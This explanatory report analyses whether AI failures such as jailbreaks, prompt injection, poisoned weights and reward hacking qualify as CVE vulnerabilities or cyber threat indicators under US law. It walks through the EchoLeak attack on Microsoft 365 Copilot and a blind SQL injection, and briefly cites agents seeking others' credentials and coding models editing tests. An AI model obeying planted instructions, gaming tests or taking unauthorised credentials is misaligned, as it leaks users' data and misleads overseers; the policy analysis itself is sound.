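# Which AI model failures fit existing vulnerability and threat indicator definitions

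## What do the definitions of a vulnerability and a cyber threat indicator require?

Security flaws in software have had a public catalogue since 1999, and since 2015 a United States law has given legal protection to companies that warn one another about attacks. The people who wrote the definitions behind both had in mind conventional software, which people write line by line and which fails when a line is wrong. Large AI models learn their behaviour from data and increasingly act on their users' behalf, and they also fail in other ways. Whether such a failure fits the definitions determines if it gets a public identifier, if developers can look it up in the standard list of mistakes, and if a company can share news of it under legal protection.

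The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program can give each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, such as CVE-2025-7021, so that vendors, customers and scanning tools can all refer unambiguously to the same flaw. The program is voluntary and international. Its secretariat is MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, but most identifiers come from numbering authorities (CNAs), organisations permitted to assign them within an agreed scope.

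The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. MITRE maintains it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, from a vulnerability, which is one instance of it in one product. For example, failing to check the length of an input is a weakness, and a specific release of a mail server that makes this mistake has a vulnerability. One CWE entry can therefore apply to many CVE records. The list is meant to help developers avoid common mistakes before release, when a fix takes little work. A few of its entries now deal with AI.

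The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that share information about attacks and flaws with each other or with the government, if the information meets the Act's definition of a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Those protections last until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

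### The AI failures in question

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Developers add safeguards, which are training, filters or rules meant to stop the model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. A jailbreak is input with which a model's own user gets it to do what the safeguards forbid, such as a role-play story that gets the model to provide a recipe for poison. In a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards".

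In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material that an AI application reads, such as a web page or an email, and the application follows them as if they came from its user or developer. Poisoned weights are stored model parameters that someone has altered, either directly or by tampering with the training data, to plant a chosen behaviour. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels any picture containing a hidden trigger.

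Other failures involve no attacker. Emergent misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised conduct by an AI system that no attacker induced and its developer did not intend, such as an agent meeting a password prompt during a task and looking for someone else's credentials. Reward hacking means earning a high score, in training or on a task, in a way the designers did not want, such as a coding model editing the tests so that its broken program passes. Emergent misalignment is a broad harmful tendency that appears after training on something narrow, as when a model trained to write insecure code starts to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. "AI flaw" is the broadest term, covering any reportable failure of an AI system, whether or not it harms anyone's security.

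### The two clauses of the CVE definition

The current definition of a vulnerability is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026. It has two clauses, separated by a semicolon. The weakness clause covers one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody tampers with the system or its data, and availability means that the system keeps working. Harm to any of these is what people usually mean by a security impact. The policy clause covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

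No "and" or "or" joins the clauses, so the policy clause could be a second way for a flaw to qualify or a looser restatement of the weakness clause. The history gives some support to the first reading. In March 2021, the CVE Program's glossary, *Terminology*, had only a version of the weakness clause. The policy clause was in place by August 2024, when the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) took effect. The clause's wording matches the definition in the disclosure guide from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC lists design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment among the causes of vulnerabilities, along with software defects, so this definition covers more than broken code. The current web edition of the guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, keeps the definition.

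But people who cite the CVE definition often cite only the weakness clause. The CWE FAQ does this when explaining what a CVE entry is. NVIDIA, arguing against CVE identifiers for models, writes that a vulnerability must violate "a confidentiality, integrity, or availability guarantee" and leaves out security policies.

Whether an AI failure counts as a vulnerability can depend on the meaning of "security policy", which the rules leave undefined. Suppose a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen. This isn't a vulnerability under the weakness clause, because no data has leaked, nobody has altered the model, and the service still runs normally. Under the policy clause, it is a vulnerability if the developer's ban on such output is a security policy. The ban qualifies if the term covers any rule a developer sets to prevent misuse, but not if it covers only rules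 about who may access which data and functions.

Rule 4.1.2 does not settle the question in favour of the narrow reading. It recommends against counting anything that has no security impact, but its examples of a security impact are greater access for an attacker, lower availability of a target, "or another violation of security policy", which is the same undefined phrase. Two other passages do support the narrow reading. The chapter on determining vulnerabilities opens by limiting the program to "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities", and rule 4.1.6 recommends against counting the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques". Under that rule, a virus scanner does not have a vulnerability merely because it misses one new virus. The exceptions are a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific flaw in the way a product implements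 it. The 2024 rules had a different exception, under which a bypass could count if the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to do so.

Under this wording, a flaw can probably qualify through the policy clause alone. Many AI failures still don't qualify, because the policy they violate must be a "security" policy. A numbering authority has wide latitude in interpreting that word, since the rules list the violation of a security policy "or claim" among the matters the authority judges for itself.

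Three other rules about what counts as a vulnerability will matter for AI products. A numbering authority should normally treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, especially when it causes surprising security behaviour that the documentation does not explain. The authority may, but need not, recognise a vulnerability in a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, and the rules mention backdoors and trojan horses. It may also recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. The rules give the older examples of encryption methods that faster computers made breakable and unencrypted protocols that engineers no longer find acceptable.

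### Who decides

In the rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so whoever applies them has a lot of discretion.

The numbering authority whose scope best fits the product has the right of first refusal over assigning an identifier. This is usually the supplier, the program's term for whoever makes or maintains the product. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to assign an identifier, does not respond within 72 hours, or has announced in advance that it will not assign one, a Root, which oversees a group of numbering authorities, must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must direct another authority to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

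The process is different for a flaw that is still secret. If the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the program's dispute procedure. If the supplier agrees that it is a vulnerability but prefers not to assign it a number, version 4.2.0 lets the finder skip the dispute and ask an authority of last resort, which handles cases outside every other authority's scope. Under rule 4.1.1, other authorities should agree when a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for when it determines that none does.

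Under rule 4.2.3, an authority must not treat the type of technology as "the sole basis for determining assignment", and artificial intelligence and machine learning are among the examples. An authority therefore cannot reject a report merely because the product is a model, but it can still reject one because it sees no security impact, which is the more common objection. Under rule 4.4.3, an authority that has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a number to use when discussing the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If consensus then forms around such an issue, the program must consider changing its rules. Rule 4.4.3 applies only when the authority itself is unsure, so it does not push a supplier that has already decided jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities to assign them numbers.

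Some suppliers take this view. OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products, and its CVE assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) places jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses out of scope and asks for reports of them through other channels. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes one such channel, a bounty programme open to issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its security bounty and gives a separate address for reporting them. Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

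OpenAI's exclusion is consistent with rule 4.2.3 as long as it rests on the absence of a security impact. It is harder to reconcile with the rule when a jailbreak ends in stolen data, which the policy's wording about model "behavior or content" might also exclude. An exclusion is also not final, because a supplier's advance announcement that it will not assign triggers the handover to a Root for flaws that are already public. A researcher who has published a jailbreak could therefore in principle ask a Root to rule on it, although the Root would have to interpret the same undefined phrase.

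OpenAI and Anthropic cannot assign CVE identifiers to flaws in each other's products. The CVE Program has given both companies temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. But the terms of the six-month trial, set out in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, exclude products whose supplier is itself a numbering authority, as both companies are.

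### The terms of the 2015 Act

The official text of the statutory definitions is in section 650 of title 6, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) reproduces. Congress moved them there in December 2022 from section 1501, where they appear in the U.S. Code (2020) and where older commentary cites them. Section 1501 now only cross-references section 650.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" something on this list:

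- Malicious reconnaissance, meaning a method of probing or watching a system to discover its vulnerabilities, if the method has a link to a known or suspected cybersecurity threat. Odd traffic that looks like an attempt to gather technical details counts.
- A method of defeating a security control or of exploiting a security vulnerability, such as the exact text of a malicious request.
- A security vulnerability itself, or unusual activity that seems to reveal one.
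- A method of getting a legitimate user to help an attacker unwittingly. Phishing is the classic case, and AI products have their own versions. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* describes CVE-2025-7021, a flaw in OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator that allowed an attacker to put up a fake full-screen browser window and collect what users typed into it.
- Malicious cyber command and control, meaning a method of identifying, reaching or using a system remotely without authorisation. The address from which an intruder steers infected machines would be an example.
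- The actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the data that a thief took.
- Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless some other law forbids its disclosure.
- Any combination of these.

The word "necessary" limits what counts as a cyber threat indicator. Describing an attack on a database requires the malicious request that opened it, but mostly not the customer records that came out. With AI systems, the evidence is often a long conversation, much of which may be unrelated to the attack.

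Most of the list depends on a few further terms. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort" to harm the confidentiality, integrity, availability or general security of a system or its information. Speech that the First Amendment protects does not qualify. The action need only be one that may lead to such an effort, and the effort need not succeed. But the word "effort" suggests that somebody must be trying to do something. The statute does not specify who must act or whether the actor must be a person, a question Congress had little reason to consider in 2015.

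An incident, by contrast, is any occurrence that jeopardises a system or its information without lawful authority. This definition does not require effort or an adversary, so the item on harm from incidents is the only one in the list that might cover an accident.

A security vulnerability is any feature of a computer, a program or a way of working that could help someone to defeat a security control. This definition is broader than the CVE definition in two ways. It covers procedures that people follow, so a help desk that resets passwords without verifying callers' identities has a security vulnerability even if no product is at fault. It also doesn't require a separate showing of harm.

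The answer then depends on the meaning of "security control". The 2015 Act limits the term to management, operational and technical controls that protect against an unauthorised effort to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. A login page is a security control, and so is a rule that staff must lock their screens. Only some AI safeguards fit this definition. A filter that stops an email assistant from forwarding its user's messages to strangers fits well, because it protects information on the system. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects people elsewhere, and the system and its data would be just as safe without it. The two filters may run on the same code, but their status under the Act depends on what they protect. It is therefore hard to describe a method of defeating the nerve-agent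 filter as a method of defeating a security control.

Companies may also share defensive measures. The term covers any action, device, signature, technique or similar measure applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks a malicious request. It excludes measures, such as hacking back, that destroy, substantially harm or break into other people's systems without consent from an owner who has authority to give it. A filter against an AI failure that is neither a cybersecurity threat nor a security vulnerability is therefore not a defensive measure.

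Under the statute, an action is not a cybersecurity threat if it "solely involves" a breach of consumer terms of service or of a consumer licence. This exclusion could cover some attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, because AI companies' terms commonly forbid such attempts and a member of the public who makes one for amusement may have done nothing else wrong. The word "solely" means that the exclusion does not cover someone who breaks the terms and also steals data, and "consumer" leaves out the contracts under which businesses buy access to models. Congress attached the exclusion to "cybersecurity threat" and the related term "cybersecurity risk", but not to "security vulnerability" or "security control". On the text alone, a report about a method of defeating a real security control could therefore still be an indicator even if the person who used the method broke only the terms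 of service.

### Five tests, and an ordinary bug

In practice, the two definitions can be reduced to five tests. Some tests matter more under one definition than the other, and a model failure can meet one definition without meeting both.

| Test | For a CVE identifier | For a cyber threat indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The flaw lies in at least one identifiable product, normally one that has been open to the public | No product necessary; a process or procedure can have the flaw |
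| Attacker | Someone could exploit the flaw | Someone makes, or could make, an unauthorised effort; harm from an incident is a possible exception |
| Security impact | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or else a breach of a security policy | The effort is aimed at the security of a system or its information |
| Control defeated | No separate requirement, though a breach of policy comes close to one | Central to the items on methods, vulnerabilities and unwitting users |
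| Fixable unit | One identifier for each flaw that the supplier can fix independently | No requirement |

SQL injection, one of the most familiar bugs on the web, is a good test case. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* notes that it is number 89 on the CWE list. Suppose a company sells software for online shops. When a customer opens the page for order 1042, the software pastes that number into a command in SQL, the language of databases, to fetch the order. Because the programmer forgot to check that the customer had sent only a number, an attacker can send "1042" followed by an extra condition, such as that the first letter of the administrator's password comes after M in the alphabet. The order appears if the condition is true, and the page comes back empty if it is false. Each request therefore answers one yes-or-no question, and seven questions are enough to identify one character,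 since the basic computer alphabet has 128 characters, or 2 to the power of 7. A script can read out the whole database this way. NVIDIA describes this variant, blind SQL injection, and points out that the database works as its designers intended throughout.

The bug clearly meets the CVE tests. The product is shop software that anyone can buy. The attacker is a visitor doing what the shop never meant visitors to do, which matches the CWE glossary's definition of an attacker as someone who seeks behaviours or resources "outside of the product's intended control sphere for that actor". The security impact is a loss of confidentiality, so there is no need to argue about the policy clause. The fixable unit is the code that builds the command. The supplier can remove the flaw by rewriting that code to treat whatever the customer sends as plain data.

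The CVE record would name the product and give CWE-89 as the cause, since every record must state a type or cause and should use CWE to do it. If the shop's search page contains the same mistake in separate code, that flaw needs a separate fix and should get its own identifier. An authority that cannot tell whether two flaws can be fixed separately should give them a single identifier. Under rule 4.2.7, an authority should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so the fifth test concerns how to tell one flaw from another.

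The 2015 Act covers several things a shop could share about the same bug. The text of the malicious request shows a method of defeating a security control, in this case the restriction that lets customers see only their own orders. A description of the faulty code identifies a security vulnerability, and thousands of near-identical requests in the server log are unusual activity that suggests a vulnerability. A summary of the stolen records describes harm from an incident, and a firewall rule that blocks the requests is a defensive measure.

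The product and fixable-unit tests are harder to apply to AI systems than to the shop. Under rule 4.2.10, an authority should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes a model that a laboratory uses only internally. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers can qualify, and the CVE Program has a tag for such products, but OpenAI writes that it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues".

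NVIDIA argues that an attack on an AI model usually reveals a flaw in the application around the model, just as SQL injection reveals a flaw in the shop software that passed unchecked input to the database. The CVE Program's rule for products that depend on one another fits this comparison. If there is a secure way to use the underlying product, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, a single identifier covers them all. The secure way to use a database is well known, and any competent programmer can apply it. It is much less clear that application developers have a secure way to use a language model, which processes its instructions and data as one stream of text.

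## When does a flaw in an AI product get a CVE identifier?

CVE identifiers let customers look up which product to update. An AI product often has two suppliers, the company that trained the model and the company that built an application on it. People in the security industry disagree about whether an identifier can ever be assigned to the model, or only to the software around it.

### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

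NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI software and models, describes a model as a static file of numbers. The file does nothing until a framework (a software library such as TensorFlow) loads it and an application sends it inputs. In NVIDIA's view, the exploitable mistakes are in the framework and application code.

NVIDIA sorts the CVE identifiers proposed for AI models into three categories. The first covers ordinary bugs in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as careless session handling. The second covers supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or a compromised download site, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where files and data come from. The third covers statistical behaviours that come with machine learning, such as memorising some of the training data, picking up its biases and making mistakes on inputs crafted to mislead the model. NVIDIA does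 not count these behaviours as vulnerabilities and expects application designers to work around them.

NVIDIA judges a proposed CVE identifier for a model by whether the model has violated a security property by failing at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is no in almost all cases. Anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to copy it, fool it or extract its training data, so an identifier for one model would only restate that a known family of attacks exists. NVIDIA makes an exception only for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned.

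The comparison with blind SQL injection is a reason to ask the first question. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack, like the shop's database, is still working as intended, and that the application has failed to control who can query the model or to detect malicious queries. By that reasoning, any CVE identifier should go to the application.

### How the case holds up under the rules

The first question is stricter than the CVE definition, which does not require a product to fail at its intended job. Under the rules, a design that works as intended can still count as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it and cause a security impact. For example, a router that ships with the password "admin" works as its maker intended, and so may software that sends passwords unencrypted, yet both can get identifiers.

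CVE's definition of a vulnerability refers to "an instance" of a weakness in a product. A CVE record must name at least one affected product and should contain enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. "Language models follow instructions that they find in documents" describes a type of weakness, so it belongs in CWE. But a model release has a supplier, a name and usually a version, so a CVE record can name it when the flaw is specific to that release.

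Memorised training data is the hardest case for NVIDIA's position. Suppose a hospital group releases the weights of a model trained on patients' letters, and a researcher finds an opening phrase that gets the model to recite one of them. NVIDIA would regard the model as behaving as expected, and it recommends system-level measures such as query monitoring and differential privacy. Query monitoring doesn't help here, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single record leaves a clear trace. Developers usually apply it during training, so it changes the weights. The hospital group would have to train and release a new version, and users of the old one would need to know to replace it.

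This example meets every criterion for a CVE identifier because it involves a public product, an attacker, a loss of confidentiality and a supplier who can fix the flaw. The case for an identifier is much weaker when a model recites text from public web pages, because no confidential information is exposed.

Attacks that copy a model through its answers fit NVIDIA's view better. NVIDIA traces them to unrestricted queries and overly detailed outputs, such as the raw scores a model computes before producing an answer. An early example is CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint's email filter put its scores in message headers, and researchers used them to train a copy of the filter's model and learn which emails would get through. The record names the email product, so NVIDIA is right about where the identifier belonged. But a well-known family of attacks did produce a specific vulnerability, which the supplier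 could fix by hiding the scores.

Malicious code that runs when software loads a model is a fairly clear case. Pickle, a common Python format for saving objects, can carry instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file. NVIDIA attributes this flaw to the framework or the file format, and notes that converting the model to a safer format removes the risk. The CVE rules support the same conclusion, because they forbid an authority from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability in itself. A framework that runs an attack program from a model file without warning can therefore get an identifier, but the file itself does not.

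It is less clear whether a model that misclassifies manipulated inputs qualifies for a CVE identifier. NVIDIA's example is a stop sign with changes too small for a person to notice, which a vision model reads as a speed limit sign. The error harms road users, but whether it is also a loss of integrity depends on how broadly integrity is defined. The security impact is clearer when the classifier protects something, as in a face-recognition login. Even then, rule 4.1.6 excludes occasional misses by an imperfect detection technique, such as a virus scanner. The rule probably excludes a login that accepts one forged face in a million attempts, but not one that accepts any printed photograph.

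### The case for including models

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wants the CVE Program to expand its scope. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), the company argues that attacks on models corrupt how a system reasons, can stay hidden for long periods and cannot be fixed with patches. It describes two main types of attack. Poisoning puts malicious data into the training set. Inference-related attacks use a model's outputs to reconstruct sensitive training data or to work out whether a particular person's record was in it. The company writes that the program has historically catalogued vulnerabilities, not malicious components, so it has no place for a backdoored model or a poisoned dataset.

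Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA agree on much of what the CVE program leaves out today. NVIDIA would keep these problems out to avoid noise, while Palo Alto Networks would include them because companies already have the tools and habits to use CVE records.

Both overstate how much the present rules exclude. A flaw doesn't have to appear every time to get an identifier. Race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations overlap, routinely get them. So the probabilistic behaviour of AI, which Palo Alto Networks contrasts with the predictable behaviour that traditional tools assume, does not rule out an identifier. Nor does the lack of a patch. The company's point about tools is stronger. A scanner that compares installed version numbers with a list of bad ones will not detect a poisoned dataset, and an identifier helps customers only if they can tell whether they have the affected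 item.

Kian and Ferguson (2025), of the RAND Corporation, took up the same problem in *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, a talk at VulnCon 2025, which the CVE Program co-hosts. They compared AI flaws with existing frameworks, including CVE, CWE and the CVSS severity scale, and asked whether these could adapt or whether AI needed new ones. They also presented two newer disclosure frameworks, CFD and CDDC. The talk included no new data, so it is better evidence that the question was open in 2025 than for either answer.

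CISA, which funds the CVE Program, has leaned towards inclusion. In August 2023 its officials Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued that AI is software, and that AI engineers should use CVE identifiers as other software engineers do. This is a good reply to the view that AI is too unusual for the catalogue, and it fits the rule that a numbering authority must not decide whether to assign an identifier on the type of technology alone. It does not answer NVIDIA's argument, however, because the database behind the online shop is also software, and the identifier for the SQL injection still belongs to the shop.

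### What the CVE Program has decided

Since at least 2024, the CVE Program has discussed which AI-related vulnerabilities are in scope. Its board minutes for 21 August 2024 mention a blog post meant to open a series on the subject. At the time, the program's AI working group was drafting "guardrails", including advice on where to take problems that CVE does not handle.

By January 8, 2025, the group was writing a statement of the program's position, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The board planned to agree on the text and then inform the numbering authorities. Two weeks later, the group reported on a survey that had asked members in which specific cases they would assign an identifier. The answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the program's minutes. Members were also still clarifying basic vocabulary, including the differences between a model,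 a system, an architecture and a set of parameters.

The group's post on AI-related vulnerabilities appeared on 18 February 2025 as part of a planned series on terminology, case studies and how to interpret the numbering rules for AI. The next day, the CVE Program's board heard that the group was collecting comments on the post, especially from other AI groups and numbering authorities. The corresponding working group at CWE had already sent some, and the two groups were cooperating on grey areas. The post could inform numbering authorities but not bind them, because the board must approve any change to the rules.

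Work then moved to a playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 30 April, a first draft and a proposal to tag AI-related records were to be reviewed on 12 May. A draft was circulating by the 28 May meeting, yet the minutes from late June still listed the first draft as due by 7 July. The group had meanwhile compiled a sample of existing AI-related records to share with the people who maintain CWE and CVSS.

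The board discussed the draft on 1 October 2025. The draft was meant to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should get an identifier, and it covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the working group told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, although "most" allows for some flaws in models. Board members asked for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post.

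There is no sign that the program has since published the playbook. The board's November minutes do not mention it, but they are weak evidence, because the CVE Program's secretariat complained at that meeting that working groups were not consistently submitting their updates. The board did not discuss the playbook at either of its January 2026 meetings, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January 7 and its minutes for January 21. Perhaps the best evidence is the CVE Program's rules that took effect in August 2026, which list six other documents a reader may need to consult, including the glossary and the policy on disputes, but not the playbook.

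The large number of ordinary software flaws that AI models find has since become a more urgent problem for the program. According to the CVE Program (2026), more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July 2026 online forum on the subject, but participants reached no clear consensus on how far the program should change. The pilot that lets OpenAI and Anthropic assign CVE identifiers to flaws found by their models also sets no rule about flaws in the models themselves.

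Numbering authorities are therefore still deciding AI cases under the general rules, and they can disagree. In January 2026, the board discussed a dispute in which a vendor did not at first consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second numbering authority sided with the researcher and eventually published a record. The minutes do not identify the product, but some participants concluded that the decision can be ambiguous when existing guidance does not clearly cover the case, which also applies to AI. The board also clarified that the 72-hour expectation for assigning an identifier starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, which is often the slow step for AI flaws.

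### Prompt injection in GitLab and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injection that results in stolen data qualifies for an identifier on almost any reading of the rules, including NVIDIA's. One example is CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track work in entries called issues, some of which are private to certain members. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, according to the record in GCVE's *CWE 1427*. The listed cause is CWE-1427, the entry for prompts built so that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

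The flaw affects GitLab Enterprise Edition (EE) from version 16.0 onwards, and its security impact is a loss of confidentiality. Customers fix it by updating to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2, depending on which series they run. The summary does not name a language model, and an administrator does not need to know which one GitLab used.

The flaw's severity is less clear. CISA's assessment, which appears in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, lists no known exploitation and no way to automate the attack, but rates the technical impact as "total", the higher of two levels. That rating seems high for a flaw whose description mentions only the contents of a private issue.

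The Microsoft case shows more of the mechanics. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. CVE-2025-32711 allowed an outsider to steal some of that material by sending a single email. Aim Security, whose researchers found the flaw and called it EchoLeak, described how the attack worked:

1. The attacker worded the hidden instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, so that Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let the email through.
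2. The recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive text into the web address of an image.
4. The recipient's browser tried to load the image, which sent the text out through a Microsoft domain that Copilot's page trusted. The recipient did not have to click on anything.

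The flaw earned an identifier because it led to the loss of confidential data. Getting past the filter would probably not have been enough, because such filters are inherently imperfect. Under rule 4.2.2.2, an authority should disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or if someone other than the supplier needs to act. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install, so only the first condition applied. Microsoft published an identifier in June 2025. OpenAI says it generally does not reserve identifiers for server-side issues, so a similar flaw in ChatGPT would be less likely to receive one.

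The attack also relied on several defects, and fixing any one of them might have stopped it. Separate CVE identifiers would have been defensible if each defect was a vulnerability by itself and Microsoft could fix each one independently. But defects that cause harm only in combination should count as one vulnerability.

Suppliers can make repairs like these even if the model remains just as susceptible to injected instructions. For example, they can block outgoing links or keep private data out of any session that processes untrusted text. Fluency Security, a vendor, points to repairs in the steps that convert a file into text before the model processes it. Its example is a student who hides instructions in a PDF to get a better grade from a professor's AI system. The student steals nothing, so an identifier would depend on treating the grade as data whose integrity the student has violated.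 That seems reasonable if the grading tool is a public product, and its supplier could at least strip out invisible text. An injection that only makes a chatbot write its summary in rhyme has no security impact and should not get an identifier.

### One identifier or many

Once a flaw qualifies, the authority decides how many identifiers it needs. Suppose two companies build customer-service assistants with the same open-source toolkit, and the toolkit pastes web pages into the prompt without protection. The products share the vulnerable code, so under rule 4.2.13 the flaw gets one identifier, which applies to both. If each company wrote its own code for building prompts and the products only call the same model, the flaw in each product gets its own identifier.

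This rule is harder to apply to model weights. If both companies ship the same downloaded model in their products, they share the weights that produce the bad behaviour, but it is unclear whether weights count as "code". The CVE Program recommends separate identifiers when an authority is uncertain whether products share vulnerable code. This uncertainty therefore leads to one identifier per application, which is roughly the result NVIDIA wants.

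Under rule 4.2.14, the number of CVE identifiers also depends on whether a language model can be used securely, which varies with the application. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an application that reads the attacker's text, has access to private data and can send information out. A translation tool that sees only the page it is translating has no private data to leak, even if the model readily follows planted instructions. A developer who gives that tool access to the user's mailbox for no good reason has used the model insecurely, so the tool gets the identifier.

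An office assistant, by contrast, has to read strangers' emails, search the company's files and write replies, so its developer cannot remove any of the three conditions without defeating the product's purpose. If there is no secure way to build it, the rule requires a single identifier for the underlying problem instead of one for each assistant. CVE-2023-44487, a flaw in the HTTP/2 web protocol that let attackers overload servers, is a precedent. Many suppliers used that identifier for their own affected products, and customers could ask each supplier whether it had dealt with the flaw.

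This precedent weakens NVIDIA's claim that an identifier for a problem common to many products adds nothing. But web server suppliers had countermeasures they could ship, and customers could check for them. An identifier for "language models obey planted instructions" would apply to practically every model on the market and wouldn't direct anyone to an update. It is also unclear whether the single identifier should cover one model or all of them, since the rule is written for problems that originate in a particular product or specification.

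So far GitLab and Microsoft have avoided this difficulty by assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in their own applications. The rules allow this because an authority that doubts whether a secure implementation is possible should give each vulnerable implementation its own identifier.

If an application supplier attributes a flaw to the model, the flaw may not get an identifier. Under rule 4.2.16.6, a numbering authority that learns of a vulnerability in another supplier's component must notify that supplier and let it decide first, if that supplier is also a numbering authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both are. If the model's developer replies that the behaviour is not a vulnerability, the finder can only use the dispute procedure or, if the flaw is already public, seek a ruling from a Root. A supplier that wants its customers to have an identifier is therefore better off treating the flaw as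 its own.

### How many AI-related records exist

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". A system of AI agents did the sorting, with one agent proposing a label and another criticising it. The system then matched the adversarial records to categories in a list of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

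| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain: traditional vulnerabilities in the software behind AI products | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks aimed at how models work | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages. Maugeri uses "supply chain" for conventional bugs in AI software, which is broader than NVIDIA's use of the term for tampered weights and data. On these figures, about two in three AI-related records describe bugs that any software might have. Adversarial records began to increase in 2024, and several of NIST's categories remain underrepresented. Many CVE descriptions are only a sentence or two long, which limits how well any classifier can sort them. Maugeri recommends that future work also use full advisories.

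Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The CVE list gained 48,171 records across all products in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At Maugeri's average rate, about 760 of them would be AI-related, and the real figure is probably higher because adversarial records have become more common. In the spring of 2026, Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 records for the year. Clubic reported that the count of recorded vulnerabilities had already passed 100,000 by mid-November. Much of that growth comes from AI tools finding bugs in conventional software, so it is a poor measure of flaws in AI products. The tags that the working group proposed in 2025 would make AI-related records much easier to count.

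The small number of adversarial records fits the working group's view that most problems are in applications, but it is not independent evidence for that view. The list contains only flaws that somebody reported and an authority accepted. If authorities turn away reports about models because they believe models cannot have vulnerabilities, the list will contain few such records however many flaws models have.

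## Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability or a threat indicator?

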